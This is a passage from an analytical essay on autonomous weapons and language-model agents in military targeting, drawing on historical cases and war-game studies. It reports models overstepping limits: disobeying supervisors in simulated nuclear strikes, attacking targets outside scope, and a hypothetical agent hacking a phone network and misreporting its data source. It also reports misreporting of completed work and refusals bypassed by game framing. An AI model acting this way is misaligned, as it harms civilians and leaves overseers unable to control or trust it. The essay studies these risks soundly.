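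Radars have most of the same advantages. A radar has to transmit to be useful, so a crew that switches it off to escape the Harpy can no longer use it to guide missiles at aircraft. But the signal doesn't show who is standing beside the radar, and the person who launches a Harpy may not know where it will strike.

### Relevant facts that nobody listed

Scharre served in Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons. His book opens with an episode from Afghanistan that *Book review* (Burt, 2018) dates to 2004. Scharre's sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border by night to watch for Taliban fighters. At sunrise the men found they were badly hidden. A girl of five or six came out of a village with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around the team. The men later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio.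 Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

The team later discussed what to do if it happened again. They might catch the civilian and search for a radio, to find out whether the team had already been reported or still had a couple of hours. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes the law would have allowed it, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age. He concludes that a machine programmed to follow the law would have killed her.

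That doesn't quite follow. The law permits attacks on people who take part in hostilities but doesn't require them, and Arkin's governor wouldn't fire without a separate obligation to do so. Engineers could also add a ban on attacking young children. But they would have to think of it beforehand, and it wouldn't protect a frightened old man whom the Taliban had forced to carry the radio, whom the next patrol might meet. An absolute ban would also fail at a checkpoint, since Boko Haram has sent children to carry bombs. The team's best idea was to search the scout, which a drone that can only fire or hold fire couldn't do.

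More data would help a machine deal with child scouts, but not with the next situation nobody foresaw. A better microphone could have made things worse, because a machine that followed only the law would have had proof that the girl was a lawful target as soon as it recognised the radio. Holding fire in any unfamiliar situation is more promising. It would have led to the same gunfight and eventual loss of position as the Rangers' restraint did, but an army can accept that more easily when it risks only a robot. However, the program would have to detect that the situation was unfamiliar. If its only categories are "fighter" and "civilian", it may put the girl in one of them with high confidence.

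### Acts that change their meaning

A soldier who has surrendered, or is too badly wounded to fight, is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), and nobody may attack him unless he resumes fighting or tries to escape. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* traces this protection to Additional Protocol I, which also bans orders to leave no survivors. A man with his arms in the air may be surrendering, waving to a friend or putting up an aerial. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, calls recognising surrender a hard problem for robots.

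Ukraine found a partial solution, which Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes. A Russian soldier who wants to surrender contacts a hotline called "I Want to Live" and receives instructions:

1. He goes to an agreed place and waits for a small drone.
2. He keeps it in sight and raises both hands.
3. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood.
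4. The soldier follows the drone to Ukrainian troops.

Raised hands have a clear meaning here because the two sides agreed on it in advance. By February 2023 the Ukrainian defence ministry claimed 1.2 million inquiries, but it was unclear how many soldiers had surrendered this way, and the ministry had published a video of only one such surrender. The procedure also does not help a soldier who has never heard of the hotline and drops his rifle when a drone finds him.

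In Iraq, American helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people on the ground can't surrender to an aircraft. That rule is easy to check, but Articles of War considers it too strict. On the more widely held view, whether a crew can accept a surrender depends on the circumstances.

Weapons can be as ambiguous as gestures. Reed, a former American military policeman who spent time at a drone school near Kyiv, describes a video of a drone hitting men as they loaded a casualty into a Red Cross vehicle. Medics are allowed to carry weapons, and some now shoot at attacking drones. They lose their protection if they step outside their medical role to harm the enemy. An infantryman who helps to carry a stretcher doesn't gain a medic's protection, but the wounded man on it is protected. An operator watching through a drone's camera may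 see only four armed men carrying a fifth.

A sharper camera could pick out an armband, but it often couldn't show why somebody was there. Reed once entered Ukraine as a civilian with a drone he meant to fly, in a vehicle that normally carried humanitarian aid. Film of an attack on that vehicle would have looked like an attack on aid workers.

The cautious default is to spare anyone who may be surrendering, wounded or treating the wounded, though some fighters would then escape and attack again. Umbrello and Wood go further, arguing that soldiers who face far superior machines are already in those machines' power and so should count as out of the fight even before they surrender. That seems right for a lone rifleman whom a drone can follow anywhere, but less convincing if he can call in artillery or jam the drone.

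### Rules that an enemy can use

Engineers could program a robot sentry to hold fire whenever someone raises his arms and waves a white cloth, but Scharre points out that an enemy who learns this can raise his arms and keep walking towards the robot. Pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime, but some soldiers do it anyway. In March 2003, American officials accused Iraqi soldiers near Nasiriyah of showing a white flag and then opening fire on Marines.

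An army can keep its threshold for identifying fighters secret so that the enemy can't stay just below it, but it can't keep a surrender signal secret, because enemy soldiers need to know the signal to use it. Any rule that protects soldiers who sincerely surrender can therefore also be used by soldiers who are only pretending to.

More data wouldn't solve this problem, because the rule changes the behaviour the data describe. If one surrender in 50 was false before the robots arrived, the share may rise once attackers find that the robots always stop for a surrender. A sensor that detects explosives under a coat would catch some false surrenders, but not one in which three unarmed men keep the sentry occupied while others go around it.

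People often can't see through such tricks, as the Marines' experience suggests, though Scharre thinks they can. But they can respond in ways the attacker hasn't planned for. A soldier might tell the man to stop, take off his coat and lie down. A robot could give the same orders. The Ukrainian procedure works partly because anyone using it to start an ambush would have to follow a drone across open ground, which is dangerous. Engineers therefore don't need a rule that nobody can abuse, as long as abusing it is dangerous. But each extra step makes surrender harder for a man who is wounded, deaf or unable to understand the loudspeaker.

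If the robot accepts every apparent surrender, the harm a false one can do depends on what the robot is guarding. The army may lose only a machine at an empty depot, but it may lose the people sleeping inside if the robot is guarding a barracks.

### Events too rare to learn from

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and soon they reported five. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command post, had minutes to decide whether the attack was real. He correctly told his commander that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

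In an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov explained that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches and that he trusted radar more than the satellites. But the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of confirmation proved little in the first minutes. On another occasion he gave a different reason, that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

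Nobody could have calculated how likely the alarm was to be real, because that depended on the chance of an American attack that night, which no record of past nuclear attacks could establish. Suppose the satellites would detect every real attack and raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night was one in 100,000, the alarm had about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the chance was one in 1,000, as a frightened officer might have believed that autumn, the alarm was as likely to be real as false, which matches Petrov's own estimate of "50/50".

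Engineers could have trained a program on simulated attacks and false alarms, but only on the false alarms they had imagined, and apparently nobody had imagined this one. Petrov had no experience of real attacks either, so his intuition didn't meet the conditions that make intuition reliable. His remark about five missiles was an inference about what an attacker would want, and it could have been wrong, because an enemy might fire a few missiles to kill the leadership before the main attack.

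A second sensor of a different kind is a better safeguard than a program or an unusually calm officer. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, played down Petrov's role because he believed the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. If he is right, caution was already the default. But a missile from the United States arrives in about half an hour, so a government that waits for radar has less time to consult or to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed. A government with missiles on hidden submarines can wait longer, because some of those missiles would survive.

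### Purposes that have to change

Sometimes a commander knows the relevant facts and still has to decide whether to go on. Suppose the coalition has ordered its drones to destroy every rocket store within range of the port, and on the sixth day it moves its supply ships to another harbour. The warehouse still holds rockets, and bombing it still fits the order. But the attack would no longer protect any dockers, so civilian deaths that the military advantage might have justified before could now be excessive.

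Engineers could have programmed the drones to stop if the port closed, but that rule wouldn't have settled what to do if the enemy offered a truce and a strike might wreck the talks, or if the rockets were about to leave for another front. Better sensors might detect these changes sooner, but they can't show what the coalition should now want. Records of earlier campaigns might show what other commanders chose, but those commanders had other aims.

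Armies partly solve this problem for soldiers by explaining the purpose of an order. A lieutenant who learns that the port has closed can then hold off and ask for new instructions. Some soldiers go further and refuse an order. Giving a weapon the same freedom would mean letting it decide which aims are worth pursuing, which few commanders would want.

An army could instead make the drone's authority expire after, say, six hours unless an officer renews it. That works well as long as the officer can reach the drone. Scharre asks what an armed drone should do when an enemy jams its link: go home, take pictures, attack targets chosen beforehand, or attack a mobile missile launcher it has just found. If it always goes home, jamming protects the launcher, as it would a sentry, but if it carries on, it may bomb the warehouse an hour after both sides have agreed to a truce.

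### When the surroundings change

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean and in "structured airspace", and calls the sky more predictable than a city street. But two well-known failures happened in that supposedly easier setting.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, about 27 minutes late. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs how the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

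An operator on the *Vincennes* picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. In the last minute before firing, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect. The captain of a nearby ship, the *Sides*, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

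The investigators thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied on Aegis alone. But Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so if it had made the decision itself, the result would have depended on its rule for firing on unidentified ones. The airliner had left a partly military airport, was flying towards the ship and hadn't answered warnings. A program told to fire on any unidentified aircraft that did those things would also have killed everyone on board, even if it had the correct altitude.

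The choice of default mattered more. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. That default protected the ship but endangered the 290 people on the airliner. The opposite default was also a known danger. A year earlier, the frigate *Stark* had held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors.

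The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down ballistic missiles. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both errors began with the system, which had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

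Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament by a British defence minister, lists several causes of the Tornado's loss. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, the rules of engagement were too weak, and the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew had thought the equipment was working. The battery was also operating "autonomously", which here means apart from the wider air-defence network.

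The Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriots wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about 0.005 per cent of the sorties but 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it had to be friendly. But a rule against firing at aircraft wouldn't have been enough, because the software had labelled both planes as missiles.

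A radar that locks on to an aircraft may belong to the aircraft's own side. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it.

In response, the Army recommended that crews operate the Patriot manually and avoid working apart from the network, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Manual control would be too slow against a large salvo of missiles, and it helps only if the crew can recognise a mistake. John Hawley, an Army psychologist quoted in Breaking Defense, argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* concludes that the crews had done what their training taught them.

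Intercepting a missile was easy to formalise when nearly everything in the air was a threat. When airliners or friendly jets were also flying, the crews had a different task with the same equipment. Whether a task suits a rule therefore depends partly on where and when a force performs it. In the table, "yes" means the reason makes the task hard to formalise.

| Task | Relevant facts can't be listed | Meaning depends on context | Enemy can exploit the rule | Too rare to learn from | Purpose may change |
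|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a missile at open sea | No | No | A little, with decoys | No | No |
| Attack an air-defence radar | Only who is nearby | A little: it may be friendly | A little, by switching it off | No | Sometimes |
| Tell an attacker from an airliner in busy airspace | Partly | Yes | Yes, by flying like an airliner | Attacks are rare | No |
| Respond to a child scout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
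| Recognise a surrender | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge a warning of nuclear attack | Partly | Partly | Yes, with a small first strike | Yes | No |
| Decide whether to continue a mission | Yes | Yes | Partly, by jamming or false offers | Partly | Yes |

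## Whether language models can judge without written rules

A large language model, like a lieutenant but unlike Arkin's governor, can use an explanation of what an order is for. Engineers train the model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. An officer can type "stop the rocket fire, but don't cause excessive harm to the people living nearby" and get back a plan, although nobody has defined "excessive" for the model.

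### Orders in plain words

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. The unit asked for orders that express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (quoted in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). The software would probably be an agent, a language model connected to tools such as databases and sensor controls. An agent plans some steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

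Davidovic gives the example of a commander who thinks there is a hostage on one of several trucks and tells an AI agent to find out which one. Older programs could raise an alarm only for conditions that somebody had programmed in advance. The agent could search every camera feed for a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, then report which truck is most likely and why. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a well-known American battle-management product, contains a language model. But she sees signs that American forces already use such models widely, citing their use in the 2026 war on Iran and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic that March.

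The commander's order is what Kaplow calls a standard, and the model decides what it requires only when applying it. Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules does not apply to the model, just as it did not apply to earlier learned classifiers. Whether the model exercises judgement depends on whether replacing human judgement means matching the results of good human decisions, deciding for the right reasons, or bearing responsibility.

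### What the models chose to bomb

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models choose. In each simulation, six copies of one model each played an unnamed country in a 14-turn air war. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, divided equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

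He also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind. A bridge counted as five deaths and a residential city as 221.

| Model (year of release) | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
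| LLaMA-3.1 (2024) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 (2025) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The expected deaths include only those from strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. They rose during the war for all three models, so a short test would have made the models look safer than they were. The choice of model mattered more than the region. The difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA and Gemini is statistically significant, but GPT-4o doesn't differ significantly from either.

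Drinkall's study had no human players to compare these rates with, but they can be compared with random choice. Each simulation has up to 252 choices, because six countries can each take three actions on each of 14 turns. A program that picked at random would strike civilian targets an average of 42 times in 252 choices, so even LLaMA avoided them most of the time. However, an officer who deliberately bombed a refugee camp even once in that many decisions would have committed a war crime.

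The list also made the task easier than real targeting, because the options were already labelled. A model could avoid "civilian hospital" without being able to tell a hospital from a barracks. Drinkall counts every strike on a commercial airport as a breach of distinction, although an airport can become a military objective if an air force uses it. He accepts that including so many strikes among the options may have encouraged aggression.

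### Models as national leaders

Other researchers have tested decisions about escalation, which are further from the warehouse but also require weighing unlike things. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models released in 2025 play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling more than 300 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers to show which were more severe.

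| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more severe one, but some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choice. No model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions.

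GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent of games to all of them, and it went from losing every game against the other models to winning six out of eight. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and a deadline may be a good reason to act. Still, an army that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have wrongly expected it to show restraint under a deadline.

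Payne's games had no human players either. A 2024 war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive, which is closer to the wording of Lamparth's paper. The war game is weak evidence about current models because it tested models from 2024 or earlier.

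Jensen and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answer twice. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. Eight models, released between 2025 and early 2026, answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The researchers shuffled the options each time.

Models gave the same recommendation in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 per cent of the questions. It also recommended actually using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

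At their usual settings, language models lack the consistency that gave Goldberg's formulas their advantage over clinicians. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but that would only make a model repeat one answer, without showing that it was the best one. Officers in the headquarters experiment also disagreed, but with one another. Nobody has given the same human experts the nuclear scenarios five times, so it is unclear how often they would contradict themselves.

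None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the figures are for an earlier generation of models. They also provide little evidence that models match the results of good human decisions, mainly because hardly anyone has measured what those decisions would be on the same tasks.

### Whether the reasons are the right ones

Language models can write out reasons before they answer, but those reasons may do little to explain the decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study whose simulation Drinkall adapted, records the "base" version of GPT-4 launching a full simulated nuclear attack. Its stated reason was "I just want to have peace in the world." The base version lacks most of the later training that makes such models follow instructions and give sensible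 answers.

Newer models write far better explanations, but their actions do not always match them. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

A better way to test for reasons is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the decision changes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed the language. Nine models, the newest from early 2026, advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The prompt told them their leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or morality. In one scenario, the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike.

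In that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of its English runs and none of its Japanese ones. Touchent then added an instruction about which language to reason in:

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the model launched far more often when told to reason in English than in Japanese. Even when the prompt was already in English, telling the model to write its analysis in English was associated with a rise in launches from 40 to 93 per cent of runs. Neither language instruction contains any information about the war. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, while five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

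Touchent guesses that Japanese texts reflect more of the memory of the atomic bombings, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Claude launched in one of the 13 English runs where its reasoning used words about morality or human suffering, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent can't tell whether the words affected the decision, because the model produces both together.

The prompt was deliberately amoral and presented the decision as a move in a game, so the launch rates don't predict what a model would do with a realistic order. But they are relevant to what a commander can leave unsaid. A sergeant doesn't need to remind soldiers in every order that the people on the other side are human beings, because soldiers already know it. Claude supplied that thought itself only some of the time, depending partly on the language it was working in.

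Models do respond to some relevant considerations. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers and found that a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which an adviser to the Chinese government should take into account. The evidence suggests that models can give good reasons, but nobody can yet rely on those reasons to determine the decision.

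### Davidovic's argument

The third sense of "replace" concerns responsibility, which an armed force will usually leave with a person. Davidovic argues that this person's judgement may have no real effect once agents prepare the information. Her argument covers agents that combine and analyse intelligence or manage a battle, in operations that may kill people:

1. Four features make agents useful for this work. They take *initiative*, for instance by sending another drone when a picture is poor. They *interpret* orders, radio transcripts and patrol reports that nobody has put into a standard format. They are *goal-oriented*, so they break an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder these as the situation changes. Their *memory* lets them use earlier events, such as a radar pattern that once preceded an ambush.
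2. Each feature transfers decisions from people to the agent. An agent with initiative decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human. Its interpretation can extend to the very instruction that tells it when to ask. By breaking up a goal, it redescribes what the commander wanted. And because of its memory it may treat two situations differently that look identical to an officer, who can't tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.
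3. International proposals on military AI require some form of human judgement. People disagree about what that involves, but at a minimum the human's judgement must be an important part of explaining and justifying what happened.
4. The way somebody selects and analyses the data is usually a large part of the reason why a force strikes one target and not another.
5. If an agent does that work, human judgement there no longer meets the minimum, even with a person present.

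Davidovic concludes that nobody can justifiably use such agents in lethal operations now or in the foreseeable future.

One of the three objections she considers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that humans needn't decide every step, but thinks this judgement is too remote. After the agent has rewritten the goals and updated its memory, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's would explain why it singled out a particular house.

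Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, but says there would be so many decisions that the supervisors would need another AI system to help them. They would then be judging whether the agent was working properly rather than whether the man in the house is a fighter.

Critics may also point out that an officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge in good faith. People trying to explain why an innocent man was charged would look mainly at what the police officer left out.

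The example is persuasive about responsibility for mistakes, but it also leaves Davidovic's argument open to challenge. Commanders already depend on analysts who choose what goes into a target folder, and few people think this makes the commander's judgement empty. Davidovic can reply that an analyst's judgement is still human and that a commander can question the analyst. Her argument therefore supports keeping human judgement somewhere in the process, but doesn't show that the commander has to exercise it.

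Premise 3 also leaves open how large a part of the explanation is enough. In the hostage case, the commander chose the aim and the trucks to search, and could look at the patch of blue before sending anyone in. That seems like a lot of human judgement. There would be much less if the agent had decided by itself to watch the trucks, found 60 more like them, and given the commander a minute for each. Her conclusion fits the second case better than the first.

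The argument does not depend on how accurate the agent is, because even a perfect one would fail premise 3. People who want human judgement mainly because it keeps civilians safe might therefore accept an agent if someone could show that it made fewer mistakes than analysts do, but people who want a person to answer for each death could not.

Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as their main safeguard where it can't work, test the agents much more rigorously, and limit how far a human decision may be from the outcome. She also wants software safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. For example, someone could write a conventional rule in ordinary code that blocks any recommendation to strike until a person has opened the original images.

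### Where the rules go

A plain-language order still leaves open the five decisions behind "attack armed men". When the order goes to an AI agent, different people make those decisions, and some are made without anyone noticing.

| Decision | Where it is made when an agent receives a plain-language order |
|---|---|
| Category: whom to attack | In the commander's words, with gaps filled from training |
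| Evidence | By the agent, as it chooses which sensors and reports to use |
| Threshold | By the agent, unless someone has fixed a number in ordinary code |
| Exceptions | In the order, the standing instructions and the company's training |
| Default | Partly by the agent, which may decide when to stop and ask |

The model receives its standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the user's order. The line in Touchent's prompt about leaders who expect to win is an example. An armed force or its contractor can write this text and a lawyer can read it, which is an advantage over a trained classifier. But the lawyer can't tell from the words "avoid excessive harm" how many deaths the model will accept.

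Training is harder to inspect. The company that builds a model chooses much of its training text and which answers to reward, and so influences what the model does when an order is vague. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The company therefore decides which requests the model is trained to refuse and which users to flag.

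Companies can change such policies quickly. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all removed bans on military use. Judging by the dates of his sources, they did so within little more than a year. Armed forces also aren't limited to the original developer's settings. The American contractor Scale AI retrained Meta's Llama 3 as a planning tool called Defense Llama, which moved some of the choices from Meta to Scale AI.

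A refusal can also depend on wording. Several of the nine models Touchent tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. An officer planning a real strike might get past a refusal the same way without meaning to, because staff routinely rehearse operations as war games. Even reliable refusals would mostly block openly unlawful orders, and they wouldn't settle whether eight expected deaths are too many for an attack on a sentry post.

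### Whether a model stays within its orders

All of this assumes that the model follows the order. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, found that some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and carried out simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and more recent evidence comes from a model that its maker decided not to release.

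On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview reprinted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also had more problems with "scope authorization", meaning that it continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

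Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", where laziness is OpenAI's term for giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. This supports Davidovic's claim that the initiative that makes an agent useful also takes decisions away from people. But initiative and overreach may not always increase together, because OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Obedience can apparently improve in one version and get worse in the next, so an armed force would have to test every update.

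That improvement is the company's own claim. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned scope in simulated cyberattacks by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's standard safeguards absent.

OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra for general use, so its lapses are only indirect evidence about targeting. They show that a model can exceed a clear limit it has been given, and that testing can catch this before release, at least when the company is willing to give up a product because of it.

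Suppose the coalition tells an agent to find out which houses near the warehouse are occupied, using only its own drones, and clouds then block the drones' view. An agent that gives up easily would report nothing, while one that works around obstacles might break into the town's telephone network and count the phones in each house. If it then reported that the figures came from the drones, the officer would trust them for the wrong reason, even if they were correct, and wouldn't know that the coalition had just attacked a civilian network. A separate program could record every connection the agent made and block the forbidden ones, provided somebody had listed them beforehand.

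## Rules that limit the machine or require a human decision

An agent that breaks into a telephone network to count residents has exceeded its orders. The coalition could prevent this by blocking the connection in ordinary code, or by making the agent ask an officer first. Most proposals for governing military AI use one or both of these approaches. Some restrict what the machine may attack, where, for how long and how often, so that the task needs less judgement. Others require a person to decide, which adds judgement that the machine lacks, provided the person has a real chance to use it.

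### Limits on the machine

Suppose the coalition has drones that find and attack rocket launchers by themselves. An officer looks over ten square kilometres of farmland, sees no civilians, and authorises the drones to make at most three attacks on launchers there within two hours.

The two-hour limit matters because the officer's check goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter the area at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 18 per cent over two hours and 91 per cent over a full day. The same drone is therefore much more dangerous if its authority lasts a full day instead of two hours.

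| Limit | Judgement it makes up for | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers only | Telling a military objective from a civilian object | A launcher parked beside a school |
| Ten square kilometres | Noticing who else is nearby | People who arrive after the check |
| Two hours | Noticing that the facts or the aim have changed | A truce after one hour |
| Three attacks | Noticing a run of mistakes | The first three mistakes |
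| No attacks on people | Recognising surrender, wounds and civilian status | People inside or beside the object |

Software can enforce limits like these, as Arkin's ethical governor showed, but somebody has to choose them. In 2021 the ICRC proposed that states ban two groups of autonomous weapons: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that attack people. For the rest it proposed limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the types of target. For instance, states could restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, which include tanks but not a school that soldiers have occupied. The ICRC would also keep the weapons away from civilians and require a person who can supervise them and switch them off. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, has proposed a similar mixture of bans and duties. The ICRC repeated its call for both bans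 in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The ban on using autonomous weapons against people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier can surrender in seconds, after which attacking him is unlawful, while a tank remains a military target. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that autonomous weapons can't understand "contextual signals" as a human does, so they are very likely to misidentify people who are wounded or surrendering.

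Such a ban would protect a rifleman in a field but not the driver of a tank, who is just as human and might also want to surrender. It would also stop an army from using a robot to guard a barracks against attackers on foot, unless a person approved each shot. Supporters can accept both points and still argue that a ban is worth having even if it doesn't remove every danger. Soldiers could still shoot at the rifleman themselves, for example.

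The strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a more serious difficulty for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. If the Ukrainian investigators are right that the Russian drone's software picked out the propane tanks, the drone was aiming at an object, and such a ban might not have covered it. A rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out the strike, as would a rule keeping such weapons away from civilians.

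It isn't settled whether this was an autonomous attack. When the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for new rules seven weeks later, they hadn't confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). WGCU wrote in November that people still remotely controlled the drones used to hunt Ukrainian civilians. Without seeing Russia's orders or the drone's software, outsiders can't tell whether the drone exceeded a limit or never had one.

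### Three formulas for human judgement

Governments and campaigners have proposed several phrases to describe what a person must contribute. A good way to test them is to imagine an officer who has 20 seconds to approve or reject each target on a program's list, about the time one of Abraham's sources gave each Lavender target. In an eight-hour shift without a break, he would review 1,440 targets. For each, he sees a name, a photograph of a house, a score (say, 91) and an estimate of civilian deaths (say, four).

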